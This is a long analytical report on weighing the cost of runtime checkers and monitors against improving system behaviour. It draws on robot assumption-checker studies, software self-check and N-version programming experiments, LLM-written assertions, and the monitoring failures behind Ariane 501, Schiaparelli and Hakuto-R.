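If the existing checker works well, a second checker for the same faults adds little. But if it often gives false readings and would be hard to fix, adding a second checker that is easy to build may take less work than repairing the first.

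The lighting example supports this only weakly, because it is a single run and the training data already included runs with similar lighting changes. The stored runs might have kept the prediction high even without the block checkers. The team could have tested this by repeating the prediction without those two checkers.

### How far the evidence goes

Cao and colleagues call lines of code an imperfect measure of effort. Some of the 2,700 lines belong to the prediction function, which another robot could probably reuse with small changes. But a line count leaves out the work of finding the assumptions and collecting the training runs. For the arm, 30 training runs of up to five minutes each take up to two and a half hours of robot time, not counting the time to set out the blocks.

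The ratio might also be higher on a real robot. The team found checkers harder to write for the arm than for the two simulated robots. The arm's planner uses MoveIt, a motion-planning library, and its mapper uses OpenCV, an image-processing library. Libraries like these reduce how much behaviour code a team has to write, but they don't come with checkers for their assumptions.

The subset experiment used only one simulated robot, and its faults may have favoured the sensor checkers. The researchers had interfered with the camera and the wheels, and in their later measurements camera noise slowed the robot far more than a changed wheel speed did. Checkers that test the camera will look useful when camera faults cause much of the trouble. If the researchers had moved obstacles around the maze instead, the checker that tests whether the world is stationary might have looked the most worthwhile.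 The researchers caution that their results don't identify an optimal subset and that other systems and scenarios would probably give different results.

No experiment moved hours from checks to behaviour, and this is the most important gap. The behaviour stayed the same throughout the subset experiment, so the results may help a team decide how to use its monitoring time but not how much time to give to monitoring. The line counts can't settle that either, because the first 1,100 lines of behaviour code took the robot from nothing to a working system, and another 1,100 might have added much less. A direct test would give two teams the same robot and number of hours, have one improve the planner and the other write checkers, and compare the loss per task.

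### Whether writing checks improves behaviour

Cao and colleagues add that thinking in terms of a trade-off can be misleading. They compare alignment checkers with *unit tests*, short programs that each test one small piece of code. According to the team, programmers who write unit tests often produce better code in less time, and they expect a similar benefit when designers write checkers alongside the generators. For example, to write a checker for moving obstacles, designers must first recognise that the planner depends on a stationary maze, and they may then decide to change the planner.

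This mechanism is plausible, but the team did not test it. The analogy with unit tests is also incomplete, because programmers usually run unit tests before release on inputs they have chosen, while an alignment checker runs during the task on whatever the robot encounters. Controlled evidence on hand-written checks comes from a programming experiment, not from these robots.

Reducing failures would also add little once the monitor is running. If writing the example monitor led to improvements that cut the failure rate from 5 to 4.5 percent, the gain would be only 1.4 units a task.

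Saving development time could matter more. If the monitor cost 100,000 units to build but saved 30,000 units of work on the generators, it would break even after about 2,000 tasks instead of 2,854.

### Assumptions nobody listed

A team that wants only a few checkers has to choose which ones to write. The sensor checkers looked like a good use of effort only after the researchers had written the whole set and tested it on faults they had introduced themselves. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* argues that designers can't know for certain in advance which assumptions will matter, or list all the ways an assumption might fail. A violated assumption may also change the chance of success without deciding the outcome, since a delivery robot with a poor plan can still succeed by luck.

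It instead proposes *factorized machine self-confidence*, which divides a system's trust in its own ability to carry out a task (its self-confidence) into five factors.

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| User intent | Has the system translated the user's wishes into the right task? |
| Model quality | Does its model of the world match what it observes? |
| Solver quality | Does its planning algorithm find good enough plans? |
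| Expected outcome | Are those plans likely to lead to acceptable results? |
| Past experience | How well have similar tasks gone before? |

Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, illustrate the idea with a simulated delivery truck that has to reach its destination before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. To calculate the expected-outcome score, the software considers the total reward the truck could earn by following its plan, which it can estimate by simulating many deliveries. A user sets the lowest acceptable total. The software then calculates

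Ratio = average amount above the minimum / average amount below the minimum

Suppose the minimum is 0 and four simulated deliveries earn 300, 200, 100 and −200. Averaged over all four deliveries, the amount above the minimum is 600/4 = 150 and the amount below it is 200/4 = 50, so the ratio is 3. Another formula converts this ratio to a score on a fixed scale, for example from −1 to 1. If every simulated delivery falls short of the minimum, the score is −1.

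The solver-quality score compares the truck's planner with a trusted planner that may be too slow to use on the road. A learned model predicts how well the trusted planner would do on the current task.

These scores replace separate checkers for each assumption, so some of the effort moves from engineering to computation. The computing time for the expected-outcome score grows with the number of simulated deliveries multiplied by the maximum length of a delivery.

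There is some evidence that people can use these scores. In a study that Israelsen and Ahmed summarise, 255 paid online participants each decided whether to send out the truck on 40 simulated tasks. Those who saw one or both scores did considerably better in total than the control group. They also reported slightly more trust in the truck and took about as long to decide. The control group saw no score, so the study doesn't show whether the scores are more useful than alarms from assumption checkers.

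The scores are also affected by missing assumptions, because the software simulates deliveries with its own model of the world, and anything missing from the model is missing from the simulations. If the charger robot's planner assessed itself this way, it would simulate a maze in which obstacles never move. The model-quality factor could reveal this error by comparing predictions with observations. But Israelsen and Ahmed report methods for only two of the five factors, expected outcome and solver quality, and they assume the other three are ideal.

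*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* acknowledges that the approach also takes perception for granted. That would be a serious omission for the charger robot, because camera faults slowed it down so much. A low score can also be misleading. In one simulation, the truck's expected-outcome score was −1 because its planner had not finished its plan, but an impossibly difficult road network would give the same score.

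Cao and colleagues' progress checkers already offer a simpler way to handle missing assumptions. These checkers detected the problem when someone kept moving the Sawyer arm's blocks. The team considers the self-confidence factors similar to progress checkers and suggests using such scores alongside alignment checkers in future work. The objection is therefore a good reason not to aim for a complete list of assumptions, but a weaker argument against a short list backed up by a measure of progress.

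### Whether checks are getting cheaper to write

Software agents can now write robot code for both behaviour and checks, and they could make checks much easier to build. That would favour putting a larger share of engineering effort into monitoring only if the effort needed to build checks fell faster than the effort needed to improve behaviour, or if a monitor that previously took too much effort became worthwhile.

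Part of the effort goes into finding the assumptions. Cao and colleagues suggest that common robotics libraries could come with a list of their assumptions, or with ready-made checkers. In *iAm.md*, a software agent generates a similar document for a single robot from its technical description and running software. The document records the robot's joints, sensors, limits and software functions, and marks as unknown whatever the agent can't establish. For example, the robot has no sensor that can confirm it is still holding an object, so the document lists this as unknown. The gripper's success signal shows only that the gripper moved within its controller's tolerances, and a programmer who reads the entry knows not to treat that signal as proof of a successful grasp.

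In the comparison described earlier, the coding agent completed its task in time only when it had the document. It used 103 model calls with the document and 186 without it. Early in the task, the agent with the document took 7.8 minutes to move the gripper into a verified position for grasping, compared with 26.4 minutes without it.

However, the comparison uses only one simulated run with the document and one without, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to chance. It also leaves out the work of generating the document. When the researchers gave the successful agent a second task, it took 94.5 minutes and 150 calls, more than the first task, even though it could reuse its earlier code.

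The experiment also measured the effort needed to produce a working skill, not a check. Without the document, the agent began with 13 failed attempts to calculate how the arm should reach a position, because it had to discover the robot's limits by trial and error. Much of the gain may therefore have come from basic facts about the arm. Having those facts would make behaviour easier to write, which lends a little support to the idea that writing down assumptions helps the generators too.

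A second part of the effort is turning a known rule into code. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to do this for laboratory robots. For example, the model converts the rule that hydrochloric acid must not mix with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, into six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the condition to test, the actions it applies to, the severity and the response. A separate program then turns the fields into a monitor that blocks the robot from pouring one substance into a container that holds the other.

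The researchers built the training data by paraphrasing 203 rules to obtain 812 examples, and five people reviewed every example. They then tested the resulting monitors on 100 simulated scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe.

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 |
| Simple text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
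| Hand-labelled rules | 54 | 4 |

Even the hand-labelled rules missed 16 unsafe scenarios, including a reaction that gives off heat, because the system had no suitable kind of monitor for them. Once a kind of monitor exists, adding another rule that uses it may take very little work, but somebody still has to foresee the hazard and program the monitor.

The loss formula gives a rough value for the automatic translation. With the earlier example's prices and a failure rate of 5 percent, monitors with the trained model's rates would lose 28.1 units a task, compared with 17.8 for the hand-labelled rules and 50 for no monitor. Halving the failure rate would do slightly better than the automatic monitors, at 25 units, but the monitors would still break even sooner if they took less than about 88 percent of the effort needed to halve it. A laboratory would need its own prices and failure rate,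 and the mix of hazards in a stress test is unlikely to match that in daily use.

Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 percent. The higher figure comes from the same kind of language model before training, with its translated rules already running as monitors, so the drop measures the benefit of better translation rather than of monitoring itself. On rules from sources absent from the training data, the complete system reproduced the exact condition only 23 percent of the time, though it was much better at identifying which actions a rule applied to. All the tests took place in simulation, and someone would probably have to review the translated rules before a real robot used them.

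A robot also needs code for what happens after a check fails. In *ROSA*, Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues (2025) try to make this code reusable. Their database describes a robot's actions, including the software each action needs and the conditions under which the robot can perform it. General rules then select an action or a software configuration that is still possible. They tested this approach mainly on a simulated underwater vehicle that finds and inspects a pipeline. The vehicle changes its search altitude when the water becomes murky and starts a recovery routine when a thruster fails.

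The developers added a recharge action, and a minimum battery level for the two existing actions, so that the vehicle would also respond to a low battery. They measured development effort by counting the elements in such models and compared the count with the size of a *behaviour tree*, a common way of programming a robot's decisions by hand. The count is only a rough measure of effort, since one element may take a minute to write and another may need a day of testing.

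The reusable approach did not noticeably reduce performance. Over 100 runs with each system, the vehicle took an average of 85 seconds to find the pipeline with ROSA and 84 seconds with the behaviour tree, compared with 175 seconds with neither. ROSA reacted more slowly, in 1.2 to 1.6 seconds instead of about 0.1, but this made little difference to the mission. The delay might be too long for a robot that has to brake for a person.

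ROSA mainly makes the fallback reusable. It includes no general-purpose monitors, so for each new application developers still have to write the code that measures water visibility or detects a failed thruster.

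## Self-checks written by 24 programmers

Developers who reuse a fallback still have to write the checks that trigger it. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall studied how well programmers do this by having 24 of them write *self-checks* for an aerospace application. A self-check is code in a program that tests a condition during a run and signals an error if it is false. It does the same job as a checker on the charger robot, but it tests the program's own calculations instead of the camera, the wheels or the maze.

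Working independently, each programmer first wrote checks from the requirements specification alone, then was given a finished program that implemented the specification and added checks to it. A check from the first step tests what must hold for any correct program, while one from the second can also test what a particular variable in this program should contain. The specification-based checks alone were generally less effective than the two kinds together.

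The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some checks tested a suitable condition but missed the error because the programmer had put them in the wrong place. The checks also raised many false alarms.

A team that budgets a month for writing checks therefore can't predict the detection rate it will get. Suppose one programmer's checks catch 80 percent of failures and another's catch 20 percent, both with the failure rate, false-alarm rate and prices from the earlier example. The first programmer's checks reduce the loss from 50 to 14.95 units a task, and the second's reduce it only to 41.95. If the second programmer had spent the month halving the failure rate instead, the loss would have been 25. A team can find out which case it is in by measuring the detection rate of its first few checks before writing the rest.

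### Checks compared with voting

Leveson and colleagues compared the self-checks with *N-version programming*, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traces to Chen and Avizienis. In this method, several teams independently write the same program from the same specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Voting can therefore correct a failure as well as reveal it, whereas a self-check only reports it.

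In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis's suggestion that combining formally untested versions of a program might both lower cost and increase reliability. The suggestion depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson had tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program, written by graduate students and senior undergraduates at two universities. They ran every version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, the worst failed on 0.9 percent of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. With majority voting among groups of three versions, the average fell to 0.004 percent, or 40 failures per million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 1.5 per million. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17, a useful gain for three times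 the programming, but far less than the factor of almost 500 that independence would have given.

Different mistakes could make the versions fail on the same inputs. Many of the faults behind these joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

The self-check study used programs from this collection, so what voting could find was already known. The checks revealed faults that voting among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs. Leveson and colleagues attribute this to the checks' access to the program's internal state. Voting compares only final answers, so it can't detect a wrong intermediate value that leaves the answer unchanged. Requiring the versions to agree on intermediate values too would defeat the purpose of writing them differently.

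The researchers then ran the programs on 100,000 new inputs and compared the self-checks with voting among two and three versions. Both methods found the same number of faults, but the sets of faults differed. A check that detected a fault's errors did so every time. Voting caught only some of them, because the outcome depended on which versions were voting and whether they failed together. But voting can reveal a fault that no programmer thought to check for, as long as another version gets the answer right.

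This partly answers whether writing checks improves behaviour, a question Cao and colleagues raised but did not test. A check that reveals a hidden fault lets the programmer repair it before the system goes into use. However, the study did not compare programmers who wrote checks with others who spent the same hours on the program itself.

### Spending on a better program or on detection

Shimeall and Leveson (1991) report the closest classical test of that choice in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*. *Fault elimination* means removing mistakes before the program goes into use, and *fault tolerance* means handling the ones that remain. The researchers applied five techniques to eight independently developed versions of a simplified combat simulation.

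| Technique | Approach | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Elimination | Run the program on chosen inputs, then add inputs that exercise further parts of the code |
| Code reading | Elimination | Work out from uncommented code what each part does, then what the whole does |
| Static data-flow analysis | Elimination | Trace how values move through the code without running it |
| Voting | Tolerance | Compare the answers of several versions |
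| Run-time assertions | Tolerance | Test conditions that programmers wrote into the code |

*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, the thesis behind the study, concludes that voting among untested versions may not improve the chance of a correct result enough for systems where reliability matters. It rejects voting as a substitute for testing, contrary to the plan to move money from testing to more versions.

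According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment also showed that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together, which is the weak point of voting. They reason, sensibly, that the people who design the tests are likely to overlook the same things as the programmers.

The most useful result for dividing a budget is that the five techniques found mostly different faults. Most of the detected faults were found by only one technique. Competence and detection may therefore be weaker substitutes than the loss formula suggests, because testing can remove faults that the checks can't detect.

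Suppose a system fails in 5 percent of its tasks. Half the failures come from faults that only testing would find, and half from faults that only the checks would catch. With the losses per failure assumed earlier and no false alarms, the checks alone reduce the average loss from 50 to 27.5 units a task, and testing alone reduces it to 25. Doing both reduces it to 2.5, which saves as much as the two separate savings combined. If testing and the checks found the same faults instead, the checks would save nothing once the testing was complete.

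Real systems will fall somewhere between these extremes. The experiment counted faults, and a single fault may cause most of a program's failures, so the overlap in failures could be much larger or smaller than the overlap in faults. The evidence on this is also limited. For *An Empirical Study on Testing and Fault Tolerance for Software Reliability Engineering*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues had 34 teams write versions of a flight application, partly because so little data existed on how well testing and fault tolerance work.

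### How many failures simple checks catch

Eight or 27 programs are too few to show how well a check will work on another program. Van der Meulen (2008) used a larger sample in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, taken from the Online Judge, a website that automatically marks programs anyone can submit for published problems. For one problem, 13,575 people submitted programs. He used only each person's first attempt, and 8,069 of these were wrong.

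In that problem, a program starts with a whole number. Until the number reaches 1, the program keeps halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Given two numbers, the program has to report the longest such sequence that starts between them.

A *plausibility check* tests whether an answer could be right without working out the correct one. The best one for this problem used the fact that no step reduces the number by more than half, so a sequence can't be shorter than the base-2 logarithm of its starting number. It caught programs that answered 0 or −1 because they had handled the two inputs in the wrong order, and some that had skipped part of the range.

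Van der Meulen mostly reports the factor by which a check reduced the average rate of undetected failures. A check that reduces this rate by a factor of k catches 1 − 1/k of the failures, which is the detection rate in the loss formula. The table uses this conversion. His figures include failures in which the program printed no usable answer, which the system counted as detected.

| Problem | Plausibility check | Share of failures caught |
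|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence | Answer is larger than the logarithm of the larger input | About a sixth over most of the range, 69% at best |
| Does j divide 1 × 2 × … × i? | If j is no larger than i, the answer must be yes | 0 to 38% for fairly reliable programs |
| Percentage of primes | Answer is not above 100 | Small |
| Percentage of primes | Answer is not below 0 | Almost nothing beyond unusable output |

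The last check is correct but almost useless, because programmers hardly ever made the mistake it detects. Its value depends on which mistakes people make, and a team seldom knows that in advance.

*Self-consistency checks* run the program again on related inputs. For example, the longest sequence between 10 and 20 should be the same as the longest between 20 and 10, and should equal the larger of the answers for 10 to 15 and 15 to 20. These checks tended to catch different failures from the plausibility checks, so the two kinds together did better than either alone. They use more computation than the plausibility checks and, unlike them, sometimes raised false alarms.

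Van der Meulen removed the worst programs from each collection one at a time to see how the benefit of the checks changes with reliability. In *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005) concluded from these three problems that the checks worked best on unreliable programs. When the average failure rate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, every check caught less than half the failures on average. In the thesis, which adds a fourth problem, van der Meulen concludes instead that the benefit does not depend on reliability.

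The second conclusion seems safer as a warning against deleting checks once a program works well, but neither conclusion gives a team a rate it can plan with. In the second problem in the table, when only 21 wrong programs were left in the collection, alongside 447 correct ones, all 21 failed in the same way. The check caught all their failures, but it might have caught none if the programs had shared a different fault.

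Even a modest detection rate can be worth having if there are no false alarms. The plausibility checks raised none, so their break-even failure rate in the loss formula is zero, ignoring the computing they need. At one failure in a thousand tasks, a check that catches half the failures without false alarms reduces the loss from 1 unit to 0.55. The example monitor catches more failures but raises false alarms, and it increases the loss to 1.28.

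A second complete program catches far more failures than a self-check. For the longest-sequence problem, comparing two randomly chosen programs reduced undetected failures by about 99 percent over much of the range. At one failure in a thousand tasks, the loss would be about 0.13 units a task, including the alarms raised when only the second program is wrong. The second program saves 0.87 units a task, compared with 0.45 for the check. The check still breaks even sooner if it takes less than about half the effort of the second program, and a one-line test of an answer's size will usually take much less than that.

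### Checks with faults of their own

The fourth problem let van der Meulen study faulty programs together with faulty checks. The program receives a string of letters and must turn it into a palindrome by inserting as few letters as possible. It reports the number of insertions and the result, so "abc" can become "2 abcba". Other programmers wrote a checker that tests seven properties of this output, such as whether the result is a palindrome and whether removing letters from it gives back the original string.

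Two programs gave a result that was not a palindrome on about 12 percent of inputs, and the palindrome test caught every such failure. But none of the tests detected programs that inserted too many letters, and seven such programs failed on more than half of all inputs. For example, the answer "2 aabaa" for the string "aab" passes every test, although inserting one letter is enough to make "baab". To detect this, the checker would have to find the smallest number of insertions itself, which is most of the original task.

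Of the 118 first attempts at the checker that van der Meulen kept, 64 were faulty. On average, the checkers still did almost as well as a correct one, except on the most reliable programs, where their faults reduced the benefit. The largest group of faulty checkers failed on text containing control characters, which are invisible codes. Some faulty programs produced those characters when they read past the end of their data, so a checker and a program can fail on the same input. This matters for any safety argument that multiplies their failure rates.

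False alarms were rare, partly because he had excluded any checker that raised them on more than 10 percent of inputs for at least one program, reasoning that developers would soon notice and repair such checkers. Only one of the remaining checkers raised any false alarms. The earlier study did not filter the 24 programmers' checks this way, which may help explain why they raised so many.

The description of the checker was also faulty. It did not specify whether an empty string was allowed, and most programmers implemented one rule more strictly than it was written. No first attempt matched the description exactly. A budget for checks should therefore include time to test the checks and the rules behind them.

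### From small programs to robots

Students and anonymous competitors wrote the programs in these experiments, and each study covered one application or a few small problems. Professional teams may write better checks, though Knight and Leveson considered their students' programs about as reliable as industrial ones. A more serious difference is that all the programmers had a written specification that defined a correct answer. Even with a specification, van der Meulen could devise a meaningful check for only a small share of the problems on the website.

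An autonomous robot often has no such specification. For example, no short rule defines a correct map of a maze for every camera image. Many of the robot's failures also come from its surroundings rather than programming mistakes, so testing the code more thoroughly would not stop a noisy camera from causing mapping errors. The detection rates for puzzle programs therefore can't be used to estimate detection rates for a robot.

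Checking intermediate results also helps in a robot whose mapper, planner and controller are separate programs, because its maps and planned paths can be inspected before it moves. A learned model that turns images directly into motor commands has fewer intermediate results to check, and a programmer may not know what its internal values should be.

Self-consistency checks could also be useful where nobody can write down the right answer. In a maze with fixed walls, for example, the shortest path from the robot to the charger should be the same length as the shortest path back. The robot could plan in both directions and compare the lengths. This would catch some planner faults but not errors in the map, because both paths would use the same map.

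### Assertions written by language models

Language models can now write *assertions*, conditions that a program's behaviour must satisfy, so drafting a check would take programmers almost no effort. However, many drafts are wrong. In *DeCon* (2025), four language models wrote assertions for HumanEval, a collection of small programming problems. About 8 percent of the assertions did not compile, and another 54 percent compiled but were incorrect. Newer models may well do better, but an incorrect assertion can raise a false alarm every time a correct program reaches it.

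Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions about what a function should return. They recognised 74 percent of the correct ones and did much worse on the incorrect ones. Plain-language explanations did not improve their judgements overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and made programmers more confident than no explanation did. In ten other sessions, developers who thought aloud often compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause. This may explain the errors, because a wrong assertion can look right if its wording matches.

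The programmers were not much better at judging how many bugs an assertion would catch. Their ratings correlated only 0.18 with a measurement based on deliberately inserted bugs. A team would probably do better to try each proposed check on sound runs and on runs with known faults, to measure its false alarms and its detection rate.

Language models could also reduce the effort of writing a second complete program, which would revive Avizienis's argument for voting. The argument would still have the same weakness, because models trained on similar material may misread a specification in similar ways. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a test of this using twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages.

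The second program would not need to be fully independent of the first to be worthwhile. At a failure rate of one in a thousand tasks, it could miss almost 48 percent of the first program's failures and still match a check that catches half of them and raises no false alarms. This comparison assumes that the second program and the check take the same effort to produce, and it leaves out the computation needed to run two programs on every task.

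## Missing and mistaken checks in three spacecraft

In the programming experiments, a check only had to signal an error. A spacecraft also has to respond to the signal, often within seconds and with nobody close enough to help. Official accounts describe how this response led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the Mars lander Schiaparelli in 2016 and the Moon lander of Hakuto-R Mission 1 in 2023. In each case, the software registered an error or a disagreement and responded as programmed.

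### Ariane 501

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the board that investigated the first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the rocket lost its guidance, veered off course and broke up.

Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was in use and the other ran alongside it, so that the main computer could switch over if the first failed.

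The units' software included a function that works out the direction of gravity and of north before lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although its results no longer meant anything. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, the older rocket that used practically the same unit, so the value became too large to convert.

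The developers had looked for this kind of error. They analysed every operation that could raise an *exception*, a signal that the program can't carry out an instruction, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four, but not the one that later overflowed. Each protection takes computing time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80 percent for the unit's computer. The developers reasoned that the other three variables either had a physical limit or were well within the safe range.

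This reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code didn't directly explain why three variables were unprotected, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble finding the assumption.

Lions does not say how much computing time the three missing protections would have used. Switching the alignment function off at lift-off, as the board later recommended, would have prevented the overflow and given the computer less to do in flight. The function kept running after lift-off because, on Ariane 4, this allowed a countdown interrupted in its last seconds to restart without a new alignment of 45 minutes or more. Ariane 4's operators had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different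 countdown and did not need it, but the project kept the software the same for both rockets, presumably to avoid changing code that worked.

The overflow led to the rocket's destruction because of how the system responded to it. When the unit detected the error, its specification required it to report the failure, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit had done the same less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer received a diagnostic pattern from the unit in use, treated it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist.

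Shutting down is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault, because the other unit will probably still work, but it is useless against a design error that both units share. In the loss formula, a detected failure then causes as much loss as an undetected one, so even perfect detection does not reduce the loss. Lions suggests that the units could instead have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's orientation. Shutting down therefore did more harm than the missing protection, since the flight did not depend on the alignment function and those estimates would probably have been enough in this case.

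A ground test could also have exposed the error. The project had planned to feed artificial sensor signals to the real units in a simulation of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of the units instead. The engineers argued that the units would already have passed their own tests, that the artificial signals would not be precise enough, and that only a model could simulate unit failures. Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid but considers a less precise test with the real units better. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. A ground test with the real units would have covered all three unprotected variables without using computing time in flight.

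### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) built to demonstrate a Mars landing before a larger mission. A parachute was meant to slow it first, and thrusters were to take over for the last part of the descent. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the following times for 19 October 2016.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys, and the motion sensor reaches its limit soon afterwards |
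| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and rear shell |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at an altitude of about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than its motion sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the navigation software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the limit rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The calculated orientation was therefore wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

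The engineers believed that the flag would stay up for 15 milliseconds. At 200 degrees a second, for example, the software would have added only 3 degrees in that time. The flag stayed up much longer. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had stayed up for only 15 milliseconds.

The wrong orientation did no damage until the radar switched on. To obtain the altitude, the software multiplied the distance measured by the radar by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. For a beam that really points straight down from 4 km but that the software takes to be 165 degrees off, the result is

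Altitude = 4 km × cos 165° = −3.9 km

so the calculation put the lander almost 4 km below the surface.

A check did detect the problem, because the radar measurements disagreed with the motion sensor's estimate. After more than five seconds of disagreement, the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. The radar was working correctly, but the designers had considered only a faulty radar as a cause of disagreement, so the software kept using the wrong orientation. The negative altitude then met the condition for releasing the parachute and, soon after, the condition for switching off the thrusters. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30.

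A test that rejected any altitude below zero would have prevented the early release. The inquiry recommended this test and several others. For example, the software could have rejected a change in altitude from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second, or an estimate that the lander was upside down while its radar was receiving echoes from the ground. It could also have compared its measurements with the timeline calculated before the flight. Each of these tests probably needs only a few lines of code and very little computing time.

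Even if the software had rejected the negative altitude, though, the lander would probably still have crashed, because it would have stayed on its parachute with no way to determine when to start its thrusters. Tolker-Nielsen therefore recommends backup landing modes along with the checks. The radar could have helped to determine the lander's tilt, and the inquiry believed that a landing was potentially still possible after the error. Engineers would have had to design a backup mode and test it under many conditions, which takes far more work than comparing a number with zero. An estimate of the work a check requires should include the fallback it needs.

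The designers had some warning that the sensor might reach its limit. Their simulations had included a case with a rotation rate above 150 degrees a second, but nobody investigated how the lander would behave in similar conditions. The simulations also left out how a parachute's area expands and contracts at supersonic speed, which the inquiry found could by itself explain the fast swinging. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a more detailed model during the inquiry, the rotation rate exceeded the sensor's limit in a considerable number of runs. The engineers had expected lower rates, so they did not treat saturation as dangerous. Nobody tested the sensor at its limit after the supplier delivered it. Such a test might have revealed the flag's true duration even without a better parachute model.

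The design was also influenced by a constant shortage of money and by time pressure. The project switched partway through from duplicated electronics to a single set. It was also under pressure to meet the 2016 launch window, which according to the inquiry allowed shortcuts in failure detection. The next window was 26 months away, so a few more weeks of work could have delayed the launch by more than two years. Tolker-Nielsen does not accept the single set of electronics as a reason for having no way to recover, because the lander carried several instruments whose measurements partly overlapped.

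### Hakuto-R Mission 1

Schiaparelli's software overrode a disagreement between its altimeter and its own estimate. The Moon lander of the Japanese company ispace did the opposite, using a filter to reject any altimeter reading that differed too much from the software's estimated altitude. ispace (2023) explains that the filter was meant to keep the lander stable if a hardware fault led to a wrong measurement. Chief technology officer Ryo Ujiie called this a deliberate choice at a company briefing that SpaceNews covered.

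On the way to its landing site, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km. The altimeter correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude, but the filter treated the jump as a sensor fault and rejected the altimeter's readings from then on. When the software's altitude estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. It continued to descend at about one metre per second. At that speed, it needed 83 minutes to reach the surface, but its fuel ran out well before then and it fell.

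The filter had made more sense for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace moved the landing to the Atlas crater after the critical design review in February 2021, when a project normally settles its detailed design. According to Ujiie, the company wanted the mission to benefit itself and its customers as much as possible. ispace acknowledges that the change affected its software testing plan and its many landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route.

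The loss formula shows how a new landing site can make a useful filter harmful without any change to the code. Suppose, for illustration, that the altimeter fails on 2 percent of landings, the filter saves all of those landings, and rejecting a working altimeter always loses the lander. The filter is then worth having as long as it rejects a working altimeter on no more than about 2 percent of landings. It may do so far less often than that over a plain, but it will do so nearly every time on a route over a 3 km drop.

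The software wrongly judged the altimeter faulty, and the fallback made that error permanent. The software could have gone back to the altimeter if its later readings agreed with each other and with the lander's speed. A crater rim causes one large jump in the readings and then a steady descent. This check would not have been trivial to add, because the designers would have had to rule out a broken sensor that also gives steady readings. A simpler warning came at the end, when the estimated altitude had reached zero but the lander had not touched anything. A progress checker like the one Cao and colleagues used could have detected this, although it is unclear whether enough fuel remained to descend the last 5 km under control.

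More realistic simulations would have been the most direct precaution. They would have taken engineering time but added nothing to the lander's software. ispace said it would change the software design and simulate a wider range of conditions for its next two missions, but it did not describe a new rule for the filter. Its chief executive said the software changes would not significantly increase the cost of the second mission.

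Draper, an American company, had developed the software, but ispace took the blame and traced the failure to the requirements it had set. The supplier of Ariane's inertial units had also followed its specification, which required the processor to stop after any exception. In both projects, a supplier could therefore have met the customer's requirements and still contributed to the loss.

### What thorough monitoring costs

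The cost of adding checks to prevent problems like these is easy to underestimate, because writing a check is only a small part of the work. NASA's experience of trying to monitor its deep-space missions thoroughly shows this. The agency calls detecting faults and responding to them *fault management*. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft, describes the task as balancing risks against the cost of designing, developing, validating, deploying and operating additional functions.

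*Results from the NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop*, by Newhouse, McDougal and colleagues, describes a study of five planetary missions that had exceeded their budgets or schedules. Four of the five had significant overruns because their teams had underestimated the complexity of fault management and the support it needed. NASA chose missions that had already overrun, so the study doesn't show that 80 percent of all missions have this problem. The paper also gives no dollar amounts, so it can't supply a price for the formula.

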